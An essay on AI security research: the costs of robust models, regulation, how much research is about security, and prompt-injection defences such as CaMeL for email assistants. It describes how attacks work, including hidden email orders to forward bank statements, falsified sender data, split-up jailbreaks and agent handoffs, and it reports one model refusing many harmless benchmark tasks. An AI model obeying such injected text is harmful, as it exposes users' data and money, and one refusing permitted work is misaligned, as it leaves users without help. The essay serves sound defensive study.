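Some security researchers think that most firms are right to spend little on robust models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as it handles anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, robustness is worthwhile only when

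z < A × p

If a model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacked, a robust version must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to do as well. Training the robust version may also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. If this adds D to the cost of each prediction, the expense is justified only if a mistake costs more than D / (Ap − z), where A is the original model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs attacked, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If z is half a percentage point and D is 4.5 cents, a mistake must cost more than $10.

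Raff and colleagues then judge how likely each attack is against an average company.

| Attack | Attacker with little or partial knowledge | Attacker who knows everything about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or recovering its training data | Solvable without a robust model | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

Organisations call attacks that require full knowledge of a model impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. A criminal who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the patient's record.

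They argue that poisoning often fails in realistic tests, and that a designer can make tampering evident by cryptographically signing each training example and its label. An attacker could still get hired to label the data, but they consider this difficult, especially when several people label each item. The saboteurs in Grosse and colleagues' survey already had that job, so they did not face this difficulty.

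Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy to protect training data. They consider copying a model mostly pointless, because the copy will be no better than the original and building a new model may be easier. For example, copying a translation service that covers more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. Their argument about copying is less convincing now. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba and several other companies judged copying Claude worth the trouble.

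Organisations call only evasion attacks realistic, since these may require only sending inputs and observing the answers. But they cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attackers with full knowledge. They would rather make attacks harder than make the model robust. A company can ask for a credit card before giving access, add rules written by people, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand to help estimate p.

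Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight published cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key. The clearest exception is an antivirus product from Cylance, for which a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Customers could reverse-engineer the product at home and find strings of text that made malware look harmless.

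They recommend investing in robustness for banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, for governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models other firms build into products. They also expect that as firms improve their ordinary security, targeting their models will eventually become the easiest way to attack them, so other companies should plan for robustness in the long term.

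### Agents that read untrusted text

Raff and colleagues do not discuss prompt injection, but their equations can be extended to it. They acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs k times as much, robustness is worthwhile when

z < A × kp / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose an assistant is 95 percent accurate, an ordinary mistake costs $1 and a hijacking costs $10,000. In Khodayari and colleagues' scan of the web, at most about one address in seven million held an injection aimed at theft or destruction. At that rate, a robust model would be worth having only if it lost less than about 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. The argument against giving up accuracy for robustness is therefore strong for an agent that reads web pages at random.

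Email is different because an attacker can choose the recipient. If one message in 100,000 were an attempt to hijack the assistant, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise to 8.6 points. Nobody has published the real rate. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre ranks injections hidden in documents and web pages among the most prevalent techniques in real incidents, but a ranking doesn't show how often an ordinary company encounters them.

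Some of the recommended barriers also work less well for agents. Asking customers for a credit card doesn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker is usually not a customer and only needs a customer's assistant to open a message. Checking a sample of an agent's actions may reveal a theft only after the money is gone.

The formula also assumes that a firm can buy a model that handles both attacks and ordinary requests. It may not find one, because adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences for language models. This strengthens the case for changing the system around the model, as Raff and colleagues prefer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes that approach. It presents designs that restrict an agent's actions so that it can no longer carry out arbitrary tasks, and applies them to ten kinds of agent. Attacks on agents are more likely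 than attacks on most older models, but a more robust model may still not be the best purchase.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Laws can make a designer bear more of the harm that its choices cause. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act does this for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their designers must take measures against poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

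The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The high-risk list leaves out many systems that attackers have good reason to fool. Its entry on credit scoring exempts financial fraud detection, and the list has no entry for spam filters or general email assistants. Under separate rules that took effect in August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attack and protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

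The United States had no comparable law when *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* appeared in 2023. Negligence and product liability law applied to AI products, but courts almost never ruled clearly on who was liable for a security failure. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that exaggerated how robust its model was. The workshop's participants thought it was too early for comprehensive liability legislation.

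American policy has since relied on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Both commitments concern safety in general and are not specific to attacks on models.

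Anderson's paper suggests that it matters who pays the auditors. Under an older American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on the results. Later schemes let the seller choose and pay the evaluator, so sellers looked for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Evaluators could in theory lose their licences for lax work, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and was not satisfied with the outcome of any of them. The six AI companies will also hire their own auditors, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

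## The share of machine learning research devoted to security

The share of machine learning research devoted to security depends on what one counts. Security might be called central if it took up a large share of the field's papers, or if those papers appeared at the main conferences as well as at specialist ones. Funding and research posts would be another sign. The most demanding test would require anyone announcing a more capable model to report how well it withstands attack, just as they now report its accuracy. The number of papers about security would not show whether the field met this standard.

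### Where the figure of 1 percent comes from

The 2023 workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* says that adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1 percent of academic AI research "by some counts". Its endnotes give only one count, which measured AI safety research. That count comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. Toner and Acharya found 42 groups, made up mostly of AI papers, in which at least 5 percent of the papers used terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". After reading samples of titles and abstracts, they kept eight groups, which contained 15,197 papers. That was 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the groups made up mostly of AI papers.

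Only three of the eight groups, with 6,154 papers, dealt with robustness. The other five covered ways to make models easier to understand and ways for machines, mostly robots, to learn goals from people. Robustness alone therefore comes to about 0.3 percent, including some work on accidental failures. The method also misses security papers scattered through other groups, and perhaps some on privacy attacks. The true share in 2021 could have been well above 0.3 percent, but it can't be estimated from this count.

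The research was also narrow. One group contained 4,406 of the 6,154 robustness papers, almost all of them about adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually pictures, altered to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in the three groups before 2014 and very rapid growth from about 2017. They wonder whether the prestige of adversarial examples led researchers to neglect related problems. The workshop's participants had a similar worry, because many of these papers assume that an attacker can edit individual pixels in the picture a model receives, which few real attackers can do.

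### How the answer moves with the definition

Newer counts give higher figures, partly because they count more kinds of research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three best-known machine learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2 percent) as being about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

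Most of those papers are not about security. Adversarial robustness accounts for 298 of them, or 0.5 percent of all the papers the conferences accepted. Adding red-teaming (286 papers) and safeguards (199), which would include most work on jailbreaks, brings the share to 1.4 percent.

The steep rise also depends on how the post defines safety. The post counts only nine safety papers in 2019, when research on adversarial examples was already growing fast. Its safety category was meant for work on advanced and misaligned models, and reliability had its own category, so the classifier probably put much of the older robustness work elsewhere.

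Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from a Stanford University institute, searches for keywords instead. It found 162 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2019 and 641 in 2025, up 23 percent from 2024. By this count, security and safety research roughly kept pace with the field. The number of security and safety papers multiplied by about 4.0 over the six years, while the total accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the six conferences, multiplied by about 4.5.

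Stanford HAI treats security and safety as part of "responsible AI", along with privacy, fairness and transparency. Responsible AI made up about 8 percent of the papers at the general conferences in 2025, about the same share as in 2019. Across all six conferences, 42 percent of responsible AI papers dealt with security and safety. If that proportion also held at the general conferences, security and safety accounted for a little over 3 percent of all papers there.

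The share is even lower when the count extends beyond the leading conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on safety, security and related concerns from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 percent of AI research. ETO, a data project at the same Georgetown University centre that produced Toner and Acharya's count, trained a model to recognise these articles under a deliberately broad definition. It had to write that definition itself because, as its *How we define AI safety* explains, no authoritative one exists.

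| What counts | Papers examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | AI papers up to 2021 | 0.3% |
| Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | AI papers up to 2021 | 0.8% |
| Safety and security, broadly defined | AI articles, 2018–2023 | 2% |
| Adversarial robustness | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 0.5% |
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 1.4% |
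| All AI safety | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| All AI safety | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Security and safety, by keyword | General AI conferences, 2025 | About 3% |

The old figure of less than 1 percent is too low for the leading conferences today, unless one counts only adversarial robustness in the strict sense. Even under the broadest of these definitions, security accounts for less than 10 percent of papers.

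### Workshops, conferences and institutes

The computing society ACM has held an annual workshop for the field, AISec, alongside one of the leading security conferences since 2008. The programme for the eighteenth workshop, in Taipei, includes a keynote on securing AI agents (ACM, 2025). In 2010 the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on learning in adversarial environments, which included Barreno and colleagues' classification of attacks on spam filters. A full conference, SaTML, run by the engineers' society IEEE, followed in 2023. The fourth took place in Munich in March 2026, and IEEE invited papers on fairness and interpretability as well as attacks and defences.

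A specialist conference helps a field grow, but it mostly attracts people who are already interested. Publication in other venues is better evidence that a subject is central. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang classified 1,162 papers on attacks and defences that 16 reviews of the field had cited. Of these, 629 had appeared in AI conferences and journals and 279 in security ones. So although security is a small part of machine learning research, it isn't confined to specialist venues.

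Security conferences are also expanding. IEEE says its Symposium on Security and Privacy accepts substantially more papers each year, though it doesn't say how many concern machine learning. Counting the papers that mention language models would overstate the number about the models' security, because some use the models for other security work, such as finding flaws in ordinary software. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in this research, separates the two groups.

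Governments have also taken up the subject. The US standards institute NIST circulated a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2019. It published a full version in January 2024, with Vassilev as lead author, and revised it in 2025. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The renamed institute supplied nine of the fourteen members of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The renaming shows what ministers thought was important, but it wouldn't affect a count of research papers.

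There is less evidence about funding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded GARD, a project that produced public tools for testing defences. In the LessWrong count, 120 safety papers credit the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and no other charitable funder is credited in more than 10. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the post's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers without such links, as one would expect if a specialist interest were spreading through the field. These figures cover safety as a whole, and they leave out most government grants and all academic positions.

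Stanford HAI compared the results that developers published for seven leading models. Nearly all the developers reported scores on the same few tests of general ability, but most scores were missing for nine tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Developers do attack their own models before release, but they rarely publish results that let customers compare models. If the companies with the most to spend on testing don't report such scores, researchers are under little pressure to include them in ordinary papers.

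### What earns credit

Researchers can easily compare two models' scores on a shared benchmark, and a higher score is a clear result to publish. Security is harder to demonstrate and takes more work. One participant in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds.

Youqian Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences in security research because an attack only has to break one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much less useful. Each new model or product also gives attackers something new to break. A later paper can overturn a defence, but the discovery of a weakness remains valuable even after it is fixed.

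The numbers only moderately support this argument. The 16 reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence, but that ratio depends heavily on which reviews existed. With duplicates included, the totals were 787 and 563, a ratio of 1.4. A single review of certified robustness supplied 162 of the defence papers, and without it the ratio would be 1.9. A single review of attacks by outsiders who can only query a model supplied 172 of the attack papers, and without it the ratio would be 1.1.

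The literature reviews cited 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper from USENIX Security, and 3 for every defence paper from IEEE's security symposium. Among the papers they cited from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defences slightly outnumbered attacks. Attacks may be easier to publish at security conferences, and defences at machine learning conferences, because security reviewers place more value on a demonstrated break while machine learning reviewers prefer a new method.

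Neither community gives much credit for checking old work. A new defence comes with a new method and improved results. Someone who retests a published defence usually finds only that it fails, which no longer counts as a contribution. They may also struggle to get the old code running first. A weak defence can therefore stay in the literature for years, and researchers may compare new defences with its original results.

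Youqian Zhang considers two objections to the view that defence needs more encouragement. The first is that attacks should come first in a young field, because researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them. But in the reviews' citations, the gap between attacks and defences widened from 2017 to 2022, when the field was no longer new. It narrowed after that, probably because reviews take years to cite recent work. The second objection is that good ideas for defences already exist and the hard part is making them work in products. That may well be true in some areas. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so defence looks scarcer in the published record than it is.

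### Whether research on language models is making progress

More papers would not help much if researchers could not tell which ones worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (first posted in 2025, presented at ICML in 2026) that adversarial research on language models has this problem. Two of the four, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic, which publishes favourable results for its own defences, so they had no commercial reason to be pessimistic.

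Rando and colleagues start from the older problem of altered pictures. An attacker could change each colour value by about 3 percent and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Researchers knew what counted as an attack and how to score it, and they could calculate which change would do the most damage. After a decade, the problem is still largely unsolved. Rando and colleagues say that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

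The attacker in a jailbreak wants a "harmful" answer, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. The prompt has no natural limit either, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever led to it. Some successes are trivial, though, as when a model repeats a dangerous text that the attacker already had.

Without a limit on attacks or a precise goal, designers lose the methods that worked best on images. They can't certify a defence against every allowed attack, because nobody has defined which attacks are allowed. They also can't easily train against the worst attack, because searching for the best prompt is close to guesswork. A program can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but text changes a whole word at a time. At the time of writing, people still found better jailbreaks than programs did.

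Security evaluations can be unreliable. If a defence's filter resembles the language model that judges the answers, both will miss the same harmful ones, and the defence can score almost perfectly without being safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may test a different system from the first.

Rando and colleagues work through six areas of research, including these three:

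- *Membership inference* means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. With a small classifier, researchers could retrain the model without the item and compare. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars. The question itself has also become blurred, because a model may know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having seen the book.
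- *Unlearning* once meant removing the influence of one training example, and exact methods existed for doing so. Researchers now try to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while leaving the rest of biology intact. A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the knowledge.
- Models that resist retraining face an attacker who can change the model as well as the prompt. A tester then has to search a space that is often a thousand times larger.

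Prompt injection fits the argument less well, because a program can often check whether an attack succeeded. The difficulties are the number of possible attacks and the effort needed to build realistic tests.

Part of the argument is already out of date, because automated attackers, such as those of AISI and Google DeepMind, can now find strong attacks. Designers therefore have better attacks to test and train against. But automating attacks doesn't provide a definition of harm or a limit on what attackers may do.

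### Objections and replies

One of the four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Real attackers don't limit themselves to changing pixels by 3 percent, so the old problem was always a simplified version of a messier one. Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could define similar simplified problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that may add only a fixed number of words, and they think researchers would learn more from them. Setting such a limit also lets researchers prove results about a defense, as they have for erase-and-check.

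Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than altered pictures, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split the request into questions that are each harmless on their own. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden answers by looking for patterns inside the model. Similar detectors for altered pictures also looked promising until attackers adapted to them.

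Some people think filters around a model are enough if they make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Anthropic's bounties partly address that worry, but outsiders attacked its filters on the company's terms, and another laboratory couldn't repeat the test independently.

The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of typical attacks but say that the worst case has "barely improved", because most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. Later tests support the claim about the worst case. AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, though some took hours longer to break than others.

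Whether that counts as progress depends on what the defence is for. If one successful attack could help somebody build a weapon, a system that always breaks in the end hasn't solved the problem. But an attacker who is after money would give up if the attack took too many hours. Rando and colleagues judge the field mainly by the worst case and by what it has learned. Under models of deterrence, the measure would be how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the best-defended systems have improved a good deal.

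The number of papers is a poor measure of progress in security. By 2021 researchers had published more than 4,000 papers on adversarial examples, yet even the best classifiers still make many mistakes on images altered to fool them. One project seems to have made Anthropic's filters much harder to break, though it would add little to a count of papers.

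## What giving security priority would require

Giving security priority would change how researchers test their work and how companies build products, even if the number of papers stayed the same. Cryptographers and Microsoft both gave something up to make similar changes around the turn of the century, though neither was in quite the same position as machine learning is today.

### Cryptography's open contest

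In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a *cipher*, or method of scrambling data with a secret key. IBM had designed it with the National Security Agency's involvement and kept the reasons for parts of the design secret, so for years outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. The 56-bit key was an obvious weakness, because it allowed only about 72 quadrillion keys and computers were becoming fast enough to try them all.

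In January 1997 NIST announced that it would replace DES through a public contest. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

Entrants in NIST's encryption competition had to publish their complete designs and let anyone use the winner for free. Fifteen designs qualified. Entrants had reason to attack each other's designs, because breaking a rival's design improved their own chances. Cryptographers broke one entry at the same conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design in October 2000 and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

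The AES contest took nearly five years, and users then had to replace systems that relied on DES, which NIST did not withdraw until 2005. But the new cipher lasted. In its first twenty years, the best published attack on AES in normal use could find a key only about four times faster than trying every key, so the attack was still far too slow to be practical.

Openness worked partly because cryptographers had defined exactly what counts as a break. In one standard definition, the attacker picks any messages he likes and sees them encrypted. He then picks two more, receives the encrypted version of one of them, and has to say which it is. The cipher is considered secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing.

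Nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as cryptographers define a broken cipher. Cryptographers can also add a safety margin to AES, which encrypts data in at least ten rounds, by adding more rounds. Encryption would take slightly longer, but the message would still decrypt correctly, whereas making a model more robust usually makes it less accurate. A five-year contest like the one that selected AES would also outlast several generations of models.

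### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft made security a priority after two attacks on its software in 2001. In July a self-spreading program called Code Red infected more than 350,000 machines running Microsoft's web server software in less than a day. Another, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for a different supplier. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to choose security over adding features whenever the two conflicted.

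The Windows division then stopped work on new features for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and reviewed old code. Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million, and the next server version of Windows came out late. In 2004 the company began requiring a new process for most products. Before writing code, teams had to work out what an attacker might do. They also had to test the product with hostile inputs and pass a security review before release.

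Microsoft counted 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows Vista's first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP's. But the improvement was slow. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the reviewers had missed and that was also in the new server version. The next year Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, which protected many machines from flaws that nobody had found yet. Microsoft also did not keep security a priority. In 2024 a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, again told staff to put security first.

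Gates could stop thousands of people from adding features because they worked for him. Nobody has that authority over machine learning research, so the comparison fits an AI company better than a research field. Programmers who find a flaw in ordinary software can usually change the faulty lines and check the result, but retraining a model on one attack may leave close variants working or weaken what the model learned earlier. Microsoft's customers could also see the damage from attacks and threaten to leave, whereas few buyers of AI products ask about attacks on models.

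### Changes in research practice

Conferences and journals could still borrow much from the AES contest. They could require every paper on a defence to state its threat model. A paper on email filtering might assume a spammer who can send 1,000 test messages, sees only whether they arrive, and will spend up to $100. Readers could then judge whether a 2 percent attack success rate would matter, and another team could attack the filter under the same assumptions.

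Outsiders could also run adaptive tests before publication, since static tests often mislead. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, doubted that enough outsiders would volunteer. Researchers had broken more than 50 published defences for older models, but language models cost much more to run, and breaking their defences takes more work for little reward. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences later that year, though they had plenty of computing power and collaborators at three leading AI companies.

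Paying experts to attack new defences would cost fairly little. Suppose the three best-known machine learning conferences accepted 200 papers on defences a year, well above their average since 2019, and each paper needed 100 hours of expert attack at $100 an hour. That would cost $2 million a year and occupy about a dozen people full time. Finding a dozen people with the skill may be harder than finding the money, particularly if the work doesn't help their careers.

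In the AES contest, entrants benefited from breaking their rivals' designs. A conference could copy this by letting teams enter defences and score points for breaking other entries. Journals could accept reports that a published defence fails, or that it still works on a newer model. Schwinn and colleagues want public leaderboards that test every defence the same way, and reviewers who value comparable results over record scores. They also want companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period, so that other teams can repeat a test.

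Schwinn and colleagues' most distinctive proposal is to study simpler problems. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a password only when it receives a secret phrase. They would know in advance that a successful input exists, and a program could check whether an attack had found one, so nobody would have to judge whether an answer was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such problems may miss what matters in practice. People have jailbroken most leading models with trivial changes of wording that automated searches had not found.

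Papers also need to report security results beside capability results. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, with and without PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. Stock attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time without the filter and never with it. But with the filter, the share of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. Reporting only the stock attacks would have left out both the lost capability and the remaining vulnerability.

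### An assistant that reads strangers' email

Suppose you ask an email assistant to summarise your plumber's latest message and send the summary to Julie. Anyone can write to you, so the message may contain a hidden instruction to forward your bank statements.

One defence is to train the model to ignore orders in the messages it reads, and by some measures this now works very well. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 stock injections on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no protection beyond the model's own training, and only 0.2 percent succeeded. They also tried 108 attacks that gave no orders but made part of a message look like information from the mail system itself, such as the sender's name. The agent kept doing what its user had asked but relied on false information, and 49.1 percent of these attacks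 succeeded.

A different defence is to keep untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and test it on newer models. With the plumber's email, it would go like this:

1. A planning model sees your request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the plumber's latest message, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
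2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A second model reads the message and writes the summary. It has no power to send, delete or open anything.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from. Before every action it can check that record against rules, such as a ban on sending private data to unknown addresses.

The order hidden in the email might cause the second model to give Julie a strange summary. But the program has no step that forwards bank statements, and the email can't add one.

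Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether this protection holds when several agents share a job. They used a standard set of 97 harmless tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel accounts, and divided each kind of work among specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model, with the optional rules in step 4 switched off. The first three columns of figures show the harmless tasks completed, and the last three show the attacks that succeeded.

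| Model | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
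| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all attacks, but a few succeeded when one agent handed work to another. For example, the coordinator copied text from a website into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a successor, Multi-CaMeL, that prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, so the second agent's planner never sees the data.

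The results for GPT-5.5 weaken the case for the design. No attack succeeded even without it, so on this test its only effect was to reduce the number of completed tasks from 84 to 64. But the test used standard attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result does not show immunity to stronger ones. The reason to adopt the design is its protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a test of standard attacks cannot measure.

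Most of the tasks lost with CaMeL failed because the planner must commit to a plan before it has read anything. If a plumber writes that he can only come on Thursday, an ordinary assistant can check your calendar and reply. An assistant using CaMeL can do so only if the planner foresaw the problem. Some of the most useful requests are therefore the hardest to protect. In the banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 67 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 14 percent when the user specified everything.

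### Threats the design leaves open

CaMeL fixes the list of possible actions in advance, but not the information that goes into them. Suppose you ask the assistant to pay the plumber if he confirms by email that the job is done. The plan then contains a payment, and whoever controls the email can decide whether it happens. A false summary can also mislead whoever reads it without any change to the plan.

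This is why the falsified facts in Choi and colleagues' attacks get past the basic design. When CaMeL's rules about data were switched off, 25 percent of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL's strictest mode stopped them all, but it had a major drawback.

| Defence | Falsified-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training alone | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
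| Progent, which restricts actions by rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

An assistant that fails at nearly two tasks in three is of little use to most people. A company could apply the strict rules only to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and accept more risk when the assistant drafts a reply. Someone would still have to write the rules, which Choi and colleagues expect to be much harder in real products than in a benchmark.

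The software can also have flaws. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1 percent of the attacks succeeded, partly because a bug made the program lose track of which data was untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues mention that the program can also miss indirect effects of untrusted data on later values, a related weakness that Multi-CaMeL inherits.

Asking the user to approve each action may not help much. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked did ask before running a command, but justified the command with the falsified facts. A user who trusted the explanation would probably have approved it.

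### The price

Giving security priority would partly mean accepting lower accuracy, including in spam filters and other detectors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that hardening a detector against attack often stops it from using patterns that would help it recognise new malware.

One can roughly estimate the cost of this loss for an email assistant. Suppose an office gives GPT-5.5 100 tasks a day like those in the test. Multi-CaMeL would cause about 21 more of them to fail. If a person paid $30 an hour took five minutes to fix each failure, the extra failures would cost about $51 a day. If a hijacking cost $10,000, Multi-CaMeL would have to prevent one about every 195 days to pay for itself. An office that handles large payments might well accept that cost, but someone who mainly wants newsletters summarised would not.

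Extra computing also adds to the cost of security. In its designers' tests, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. According to *ToolFence* (2026), it also runs significantly slower than simple filters because it has to write longer programs. The expense matters less as computing gets cheaper, but people still have to wait for an answer.

Refusals can be a bigger drawback than either. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted 52 of the 97 harmless tasks as refused by Claude Fable 5. (It completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so the count presumably includes tasks it refused in any of the three set-ups.) They suspect that the model refused more often because it detected that the benchmark was built around attacks, in which case real users would see fewer refusals. The model completed 91 percent of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84 percent with either version. Anthropic's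 production filters for weapons questions have shown that refusals need not be this common.

Careful work also delays release. Microsoft could ship a version of Windows late because most of its customers had no alternative, but an AI company with close rivals may not be able to wait two months.

A company can also choose to give up some capability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that anyone can download. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material. This limits what a criminal can do with the model, though it does not make the model harder to fool. The limit matters for an open model because nobody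 can recall it after release.

Moonshot's sacrifice was modest. The released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3 percent of the hacking test, and it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of ordinary coding. Anyone who wanted the missing hacking ability could get much of it from a rival open model by DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test. Moonshot did show that a company will publish a lower score than it could have achieved.

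### Whether the research is about security at all

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues criticised most of the work on defending against altered pictures, which Goodfellow had helped to start studying. They argued that the usual contest, in which an attacker makes changes too small to notice, matched no real security problem they could find. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. They thought research on unnoticeable changes could be worth doing, but that researchers should present it as machine learning rather than security.

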